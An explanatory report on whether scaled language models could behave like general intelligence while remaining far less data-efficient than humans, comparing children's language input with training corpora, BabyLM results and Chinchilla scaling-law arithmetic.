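# Whether scaled language models could behave like general intelligence while staying far less efficient than the human brain

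## Scaling, efficiency and what is being claimed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then train further on tasks and feedback. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. Since about 2019, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more parameters, training data and computation while keeping the same basic method. The models have improved greatly, but a leading model uses far more text and electricity than a person needs to become competent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about whether scaled LLMs could behave like such a system while staying much less efficient than a brain, or whether new ideas are needed first. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the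 words "efficient" and "AGI" to mean different things.

### How developers make a language model

In November 2026 a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six LLMs with their training data and code. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the whole process, which most developers keep partly private.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The larger K2-Horizon models have a fixed vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest has 64,256, so it needs more tokens for the same passage. A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The largest of the six models has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts.

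Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. For each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a model that gave it 1 in 1,024 gets a penalty of 10 bits. An automatic procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. The average penalty on text that the model has not seen is its loss, and lower is better. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. The K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages,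 and four of the smaller models in its family were trained on about 22 trillion. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that software had generated or rewritten them. A shorter stage follows, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material with longer documents.

The developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or finding a fact with a search engine. A verifier scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team trained separate copies of its flagship model in five areas, including tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one.

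Reinforcement learning gives much less guidance per token than pretraining, where the model is corrected on every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem may run to many thousands of tokens and receive only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimated that training on the longest chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. That figure dates from the generation of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, but the reason behind it still holds wherever the only feedback is a pass or fail at the end. Developers compensate by having a model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

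Developers then usually freeze the weights (the parameters) and release the model. A frozen model can still pick up the rules of a game or the contents of a contract during a session, because that text stays within its context window, the span of text it can process at once. But the session does not change the parameters. Released LLMs mostly lack continual learning, which is lasting change from new experience after training.

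Scaling began with pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes pretraining as the dominant form of scaling from 2019 to 2024. Developers then also began to increase the computation spent on each use, by having the model generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They have scaled up reinforcement learning as well. The basic method has also changed somewhat over this period. The K2 team, for example, altered how its models compute attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The meaning of a claim that "scaling alone" will or will not reach AGI therefore depends a good deal on how much engineering the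 phrase covers.

### Four measures of efficiency

Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, according to an estimate from Dwarkesh Podcast. The K2 flagship's pretraining used about 75,000 times as many tokens.

Compute efficiency is measured by counting arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two of the K2 models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, one with 32.2 billion active parameters and the other with 4.7 billion. The rule gives roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the first and 0.6 × 10²⁴ for the second, but *K2-Horizon* reports that the model with fewer active parameters nearly matches the other. A change of design therefore cut the computation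 to about a seventh and left data efficiency unchanged.

Energy efficiency is how little energy a system uses to learn a skill or carry out a task. It depends on both the number of operations and the hardware, since a newer chip can do the same arithmetic with less electricity. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* assumes that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so a 90-minute session of unfamiliar games uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth about 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

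Action efficiency is how few actions a learner needs to work out and solve a new environment. If a person finishes a new puzzle in 40 moves and a program that tries things blindly takes 4,000, the person is a hundred times more action-efficient. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the environment, not the reasoning between them. A system can therefore use more computation to reduce its number of moves, by working through a great deal of text before each one, and score well on action efficiency but badly on computational efficiency.

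The cost of training should also be separated from the cost of use. If training costs *T*, each use costs *u*, and people use the model *N* times, then the average cost per use is *T*/*N* + *u*. If training costs $500 million, it adds 50 cents to each session over a billion sessions, and 5 cents over ten billion. Human education costs can't be spread this way, because every new lawyer has to go through law school. A model can therefore learn very inefficiently and still be cheap to use. Spreading the cost of training helps less with skills that few people need, where *N* is small, and it doesn't reduce *u*. Long chains of reasoning raise *u*, and some analysts expect this burden to last because the cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly, so an answer that is expensive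 today may soon be cheap.

### What would count as AGI

Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He includes inventing a theory like general relativity, creating a new genre of art and matching the bodily skill of an athlete. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally weighted components. Both definitions concern what a system can do, and neither limits the data or energy used to reach that ability, so a model that needed far more of both than a human does could still qualify.

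The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, a system that learns less efficiently than a human is not AGI, whatever it achieves, so no experiment could produce an inefficient AGI. The idea goes back to François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, who argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He would instead judge intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for.

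*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares such definitions and finds that those based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them. It also finds that Chollet's may be too narrow, because he tied it to one class of abstract puzzle and a test of it may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Both objections have merit, but the two kinds of definition are more similar than they look.

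One reason is that learning is itself a human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that lists ten faculties, including learning, and assesses what a system accomplishes, not how. People and machines would get the same held-out tasks, with the same instructions and worked examples. If an adult can master a task from three examples and a model needs a thousand, the model will fail that item. Performance tests of this kind therefore penalise a model that learns slowly during the test, even though they ignore how inefficiently it was trained.

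The foundation's definition doesn't specify which resource must be used "as efficiently". *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as candidates, then uses the number of actions to stand for all of them. That count excludes the trillions of tokens used in pretraining and the electricity used for each move. A model could therefore meet the human standard for actions while using far more of every other resource than a person does. One model has done so on this benchmark, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, partly because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

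The weaker notion of AGI-like behaviour is the useful one for asking whether scaling can suffice. It requires human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, regardless of the resources used, so efficiency can be measured separately.

### What models can and cannot do in December 2026

As of December 2026 the most striking results are in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it together with the company's model Claude, which he wrote "far outpaced me near the finish line". Some forecasters had expected the problem to stand until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every logical step. No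 person could read it all, but several versions of the core program exist, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day after its release, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, and described the tier as saturated. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had set a record of 38% on that tier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the tier's 48 problems at the time of that record, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the ones Epoch had held back, according to Epoch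 AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Scores are lower on other work. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, 40.9% on the company's data-science tasks and 59.3% on a computer-use test called Agents' Last Exam. These results include no human scores, so they show room for improvement but not how far the model is from human performance. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, performance is uneven because models do best where pretraining has covered the subject and answers can be checked exactly. Much ordinary work meets neither condition, unlike mathematics with a proof checker, which meets both. Transformer observes that models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clearly right move, and that knowing every driving manual does not enable an LLM to drive a car. In February 2026, before Astra, Hassabis named consistency, continual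 learning and long-term planning as the main gaps, Business Standard reported. Scores have improved since then, but the gap in continual learning remains as long as developers keep freezing the models' weights.

People who accept this evidence take three positions on where it leads. Some think scaling is enough and its cost is tolerable, because developers pay for training once and can spread the expense over billions of uses. Hassabis thinks it more likely that scaled models will be one necessary component of AGI and that one or two major ideas are still missing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI and is building systems that learn to predict how the world changes.

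## The words a child hears and the text a model reads

Language allows the most direct comparison of data efficiency, because researchers can estimate how many words a child takes in and many developers publish how much text they use. A recent LLM is trained on tens of thousands of times as much text as even a well-read adult takes in. It is harder to tell how much of that difference comes from a worse way of learning, because a person also sees, touches and talks, starts life with an evolved brain, and ends up knowing different things from a model.

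### Counting the words

Nobody has recorded everything one person hears from birth to adulthood, so the estimates come from samples. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) state in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from under 100 million words. They help run BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on small amounts of text, which uses a 13-year-old as its point of comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear or read 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, sixteen waking hours a day come to about 12 million words a year and 210 million by age 18.

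Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the upper bound on what children hear at about a million words a month, for those in talkative surroundings, and the lower bound at about a tenth of that, for those who hear little language. By age 20 the totals are roughly 200 million and 30 million words. Keen readers add perhaps 10 million words a year, which could bring a literate 20-year-old to 400 million. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, give a higher estimate of up to a billion words by age 13.

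Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. The training sets of the K2 models of November 2026 fall within that range. Patel estimates that the leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. In the table below, a token counts as three-quarters of an English word.

| Person | Language taken in | Ratio to a 15-trillion-token model | Ratio to a 40-trillion-token model |
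|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little language heard (Frank) | 30 million words | 375,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Age 13 (BabyLM) | 100 million words | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| Adulthood (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 200 million tokens | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Age 20, keen reader (Frank) | 400 million words | 28,000 | 75,000 |

In 2023 Frank estimated that language models receive 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He compared children with GPT-3, at 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about a trillion. The ratio has grown since then because developers chose to use more text, while children hear about as much as before.

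That history shows a weakness in the ratio, which compares how much text each learner received rather than how much it needed. The two learners also reach different levels of ability. Most 13-year-olds can't write working software or summarise a patent in German, and an LLM can do both. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and measure what it learns.

Frank proposed three explanations for the gap, all of which could be true. Evolution may equip infants with some understanding of objects, agents and events before they know any words. Children may use their senses to connect words to things. They also learn by taking part in conversations, often with adults who simplify their speech. Frank added that some of the gap may come from testing, since experimenters usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models difficult ones.

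### Models trained on a child's budget

BabyLM has two main tracks, which limit training text to 100 million and 10 million words. The organisers supply a corpus of talk with children, film subtitles, children's stories, everyday conversation and Simple English Wikipedia, though entrants may use other text instead. Since 2025, a model may go through its training corpus only about ten times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that this limit was added because more computation had brought higher scores in 2024 and because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

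The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the leading entries of the first three contests with related experiments. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90%, and their pooled judgements score 96%.

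A model trained on about as many words as a child hears comes close to an adult on common grammar. Some of the 2025 entries also did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Trillions of extra tokens seem to add little to basic grammar. They matter more for other abilities, and the small models still fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks.

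The small models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue for innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2-style model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It hardly beat guessing on forming questions, even after 50 million words. Children have heard roughly 50 million words by about age five, when their grammar is adult-like. The small models had also gone through their text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from LLMs neither show that grammar can be learned from a child's input without an innate bias towards language nor rule it out.

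Some changes in method have helped a good deal. A GPT-2 model, which predicts the next word, scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. ELC-BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and its layers are connected differently. It scored 80% after training on 10 million words, so on this test its better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. GPT-BERT combines next-word prediction with filling in hidden words.

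The entrants' most popular idea has been to present easy text before hard text, but this has brought no consistent gain. Talk with children also doesn't seem to be especially good training material. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from transcripts of such talk scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. This is evidence against the part of Frank's third explanation that concerns simplified speech, at least for learners built like LLMs. Bazin and colleagues point out that children may respond to something the transcripts leave out, such as who is talking to them.

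Mayer Martins and colleagues tested the other part, interaction. Their small student model generated 331,200 stories, and a larger Llama model, the teacher, graded each one for readability, coherence and creativity. A student trained on 90 million words of text and then 1 million words with this feedback got better grades than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The 1 million words of interaction therefore improved grades more than an extra 410 million words of ordinary pretraining. However, the grades came from the same teacher that had trained the student, and Meta had trained that teacher on trillions of tokens. A student first trained on only 20 million words learned almost nothing from the feedback. Choshen and colleagues report that no interaction-trained entry in the contest beat the text-only models.

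Progress in the larger track has been slow. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, under the new limits as a baseline for 2025, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the 2025 winner. In the 10-million-word track, a new method won narrowly, by 58.3 to 57.3. It concentrates training on the words the model predicts least accurately.

On the public leaderboard of 8 September 2026, the top entry in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that carried out the research itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report an overall score of 42.25, against 41.80 for the closest rival team. The score averages nine different kinds of measure, including how well a model's predictions match human reading times, so it isn't a percentage of human ability. The ten entries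 that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test. On everyday physical common sense they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%.

In the 100-million-word track, the best English BLiMP score in early May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil later took sixth place among 55 entries with the model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). They added a second kind of attention that passes on how two words relate, separately from what each word means. It improved grammar scores in controlled tests on 10 million words.

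In-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from the prompt alone, has hardly appeared at this scale. The BabyLM organisers considered testing entries this way but gave up because models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the internal machinery for in-context learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a whole upbringing. Frank notes that even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. People are clearly more data-efficient here too, but the machinery starts to form after thousands of times fewer than 15 trillion tokens, so the headline ratio is a poor guide to how much text any particular ability requires.

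### Teaching people and models the same facts

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to teach something new to an adult and a trained LLM, both of which already know a great deal. Han and McClelland did this in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), using an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. During training, learners saw only eight statements, each comparing neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and answered true or false. The test then covered every pair in both directions, 40 statements in all, so learners had to reverse what they had learned ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and chain facts together.

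Seventy-two people went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models of about 70 billion parameters on the same statements, training them further so that the new facts changed their weights. Each run made 75 passes through the statements. In a separate condition, they left the weights unchanged and put the statements, with their answers, in the prompt.

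People took about ten repetitions to pass 90% accuracy on the statements, and the fine-tuned models took 35. This factor of 3.5 is much smaller than the ratios for pretraining, although Han and McClelland acknowledge that it depends on the training settings. With the statements in the prompt, the models needed only two repetitions.

Models and people differed more on the test. The fine-tuned models remembered every statement but performed at chance when they had to reverse one. Their overall accuracy was 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it put Presley first. People scored 90% and 86%. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because they exclude 18 of the 72 participants, who had not learned the original statements well enough. With the statements in the prompt, models did better than after fine-tuning but still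 worse than people.

Many of the successful participants had worked out the full ranking, although nobody had asked them to. When Han and McClelland gave one of the 2024 models they tested that ranking as a single line of text, it answered almost perfectly. The model could use a good summary of the facts but had not produced one without being asked. Newer models that reason at length may well build the ranking themselves when the facts are in the prompt, but that would not fix what fine-tuning does to the weights, where a model has to store lasting knowledge.

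Patel makes a similar point about professional skills. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only made up for what a person gets from evolution and childhood, that would not explain why models also need so much data to learn later skills.

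### What a child sees

Yann LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of a child's data. At a Paris summit, Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quoted him as saying that a four-year-old "has seen as much data as the biggest LLM". In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun put the child well ahead. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours:

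2,000,000 × 10 bytes × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 1,150 terabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, so on these figures the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

The rate of 10 bytes a second per fibre is too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information cells in guinea-pig retinas transmit when they respond to natural scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends some 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of the earlier rate. The two eyes also see largely the same scene. If the second eye adds a fifth to what the first one sends, the total is 12 million bits a second. At that rate, a 12-year-old who has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

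The estimate for text also needs updating. Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, if a token averages four characters and each character carries about one bit. By that estimate, a child has received about four times as much information through vision by age four, and 15 times as much by age 12. LeCun's claim still holds in a weaker form, but the factor of 15 overstates the child's advantage because much of what the eye sends is repetitive over minutes and days. A child looks at the same bedroom every morning, for example. Leading models also now train on images as well as text.

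Patel reaches the opposite result by counting in tokens. He estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a model's training text. At 100 billion tokens, each would represent about 24,000 bits from the retina, while a text token carries about four bits. There is no agreed way to convert sensory data into text tokens, so the totals cannot show whether the person or the model received more useful information.

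People who were born blind provide better evidence. They receive no visual data, yet Patel argues that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, except on tasks that need sight. He makes the same argument about deaf people, and others have made it about people who are both deaf and blind. If the volume of visual data explained human learning, people born without it should be much worse at reasoning and language. Patel cites no studies, and his claim that deaf people take in far less language than hearing people is doubtful for deaf children of fluent signers, who may see as much language as other children hear.

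LeCun replies that blind children use touch. The strength of this reply depends on how much data touch and the other remaining senses supply, and guesses range from under 1% of all sensory input to about half. But if touch can replace sight, the amount of data may matter much less than having some contact with a world that responds to the child's actions.

Giving small models pictures has not closed the gap so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* did improve on earlier baselines, but it confirmed that models trained on images and text tend to do worse on tests of language alone. These results are weak evidence about children, because the models were trained on captioned still photographs, which reproduce little of the context in which a child learns a word.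 A child who hears "zebra" at the zoo already knows what an animal is and can see which one the speaker is pointing at. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made image data supplied to entrants held the models back.

### What a genome can hold

The remaining explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. On this view, it is unfair to count only the words a child hears, because hundreds of millions of years of selection prepared the brain to learn from them.

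A child inherits the results of evolution mainly through the genome, which is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possible letters and so worth two bits, for a total of 0.75 gigabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size at one byte per letter, so the correct figure strengthens his argument. The K2 flagship's 375 billion parameters occupy 750 gigabytes at two bytes each, a thousand times the size of the genome, and Patel puts the leading models at terabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A child therefore can't inherit anything like a set of trained weights and must acquire most of the detail during life.

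A short program can still greatly change how fast a system learns. The genome could specify the layout of the brain, the rules by which connections change, and the errors or rewards that drive those changes. It could also build in a few broad expectations, such as the knowledge of objects and agents that Frank mentions. Brasoveanu and colleagues point to an experiment by Marcus and colleagues (1999), in which seven-month-old infants learned a pattern such as ABA from a few syllables and recognised it in new ones. This suggests an innate readiness to pick out abstract patterns, although the infants could also have learned some of this ability since birth.

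Machine learning also has examples of compact preparation that helps a model learn. ELC-BERT's advantage over GPT-2 came from design choices that take very little code. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid-based simulations before training it on any language. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation, which also worked better than preparing the model with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. A genome could similarly prepare a brain for learning without storing any facts about the world. These gains are small compared with a ratio of 100,000, though, and nobody has yet found a way to give an LLM a child's data efficiency in every area.

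A genome can also make the brain very large while storing almost no extra information. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times the number of parameters Patel attributes to the leading models, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same loss.

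## Whether a larger model would need less data

Scaling could narrow the gap in data efficiency between models and children if the brain's size explains a good part of it, but the standard formula relating size, data and loss suggests that this would help only a little. By that formula, a model with unlimited parameters would still need about a seventh as much text as a model trained with the usual balance of size and text to reach the same loss. A 13-year-old has taken in less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as a recent model. Other methods also save data, mostly by using more computation, with measured savings so far of about twofold to seventeenfold.

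### The brain as a very large network

The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, according to a LessWrong essay that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to. The essay compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 times as large as Mythos, and 30 times as large as leading models if they have 5 trillion parameters, as Patel estimates.

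The essay attributes this difference to which resources were scarce. Developers have had plenty of text but limited computation, so they got the best results by dividing the computation between a larger model and more text. An animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, but natural selection could add synapses, although these use more energy. That would have favoured a very large network that learns from little experience.

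The ratio of 15 could be far too low or far too high, however, because nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one simulated cortical neuron, which suggests that counting synapses understates the brain's equivalent parameter count. But they didn't test how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and Byrnes argues that much of what a cell does may be irrelevant to its function. Similarly, engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter model, although in a computer it only switches on and off. The parameter count for models is uncertain too. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, and the K2 flagship uses only about 6% of its parameters for any one token.

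Byrnes grants that the argument from size is coherent but thinks it is wrong. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and plan with an internal model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of an LLM.

Experiments on small models give direct evidence that size helps. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and estimated how often each tested fact appeared there. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, a Llama-style model answered 29.1% of questions correctly with 208 million parameters and 32.7% with 360 million. On more common facts, the larger model did no better. The smaller Llama-style model also slightly beat a GPT-2-style model with 355 million parameters, so a better design made up for a 1.7-fold difference in size.

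### What unlimited parameters would save

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of size with the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen, here in natural logarithms.
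- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the penalty for limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited data. The fit supplies the constants A, B, *a* and *b*.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters must train on 1% less text. The extra parameters lower the size penalty by about 0.01 × *a* × A/N^a. The missing text raises the data penalty by about 0.01 × *b* × B/D^b. At the best division of the budget these changes cancel, which gives the condition for compute-optimal training:

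aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The size penalty is then *b*/*a* times the data penalty. If N now grows without limit, the size penalty disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a data penalty 1 + *b*/*a* times as large as before. Because the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^b, the text needed falls by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28, which makes the factor about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that these constants fit the data badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to a different collection of web text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and got 0.353 for both exponents, which also gives 7.1. Patel's figure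 of about ten, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, is slightly high.

The brain's supposed size advantage is finite, so it would save less data than an infinitely large model would. With the corrected constants, a model 15 to 30 times larger than a compute-optimal one could reach the same loss with about a quarter of the text.

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large version would have needed about 190 billion tokens to match its performance. A 13-year-old has taken in roughly 130 million tokens, so even the infinitely large model would need about 1,400 times as much language as the child.

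Patel's argument applies to a compute-optimal model, which sees about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. One of the K2 models has 32.2 billion active parameters and trained on 22 trillion tokens, nearly 700 per parameter. If the formula holds at that ratio, the size penalty in such a model is about four times the data penalty, and unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of about 77. A larger model could therefore save considerably more data than Patel estimated. But even with unlimited parameters, it would still need about 290 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times what a 13-year-old has taken in.

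### Limits of the formula

The Chinchilla law summarises a set of DeepMind training runs, none of which came close to a brain's ratio of parameters to data. A 13-year-old has about a million synapses for every token heard, while a few of the runs had more than 2.5 parameters per token. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than models that used similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain this and excluded the five worst from their main fit. In those runs, at least, large models trained on little text did worse than the formula predicts.

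The formula also extrapolates poorly in general. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the DeepMind runs that used less computation and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap grew.

The constants also depend on how developers train their models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, comparable to the amount of language a person encounters growing up, with no limit on computation. Under ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it had memorised too much of its training text. The Stanford team then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and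 loss kept falling as models grew.

Even so, making the model larger would save little more data. The ordinary method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the improved 1.4-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from four model sizes and estimated that unlimited parameters would raise this factor only to 2.29. That supports Patel's view that size alone cannot produce a child's efficiency, although the largest model had just seven parameters per token and nobody has tried anything near a million.

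Equal loss also does not mean equal ability. According to the essay that Byrnes answered, language models of 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. A person would therefore have a higher loss than a modern LLM, even while reasoning better about an unfamiliar problem. Developers can use the formula to estimate how much text they could save while keeping a model's loss the same, but a child never reaches that loss and does not need to. Dividing the child–model ratio by seven or 77 is a useful check on the argument from size, but the result does not measure how much better the brain's learning method is.

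### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to reduce the need for new text is to reuse existing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs, or passes through the same text, worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimated that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300. Each repeated pass adds as much computation as the same amount of new text would.

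Larger models got less out of repetition when the text stayed the same. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This counts against the idea that a brain-sized LLM could make up for scarce text by rereading it, at least with the settings Chai and Xiong used. Better settings can make more epochs useful. When *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tuned the number of examples in each update along with measures against memorising, the best stopping point moved from 20 epochs to 32 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 112 to 240 for a model a tenth of that size.

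Developers can further reduce the data they need by training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens performed as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as many tokens. They estimate that this multiple would approach 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and use as one of its models, but a single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

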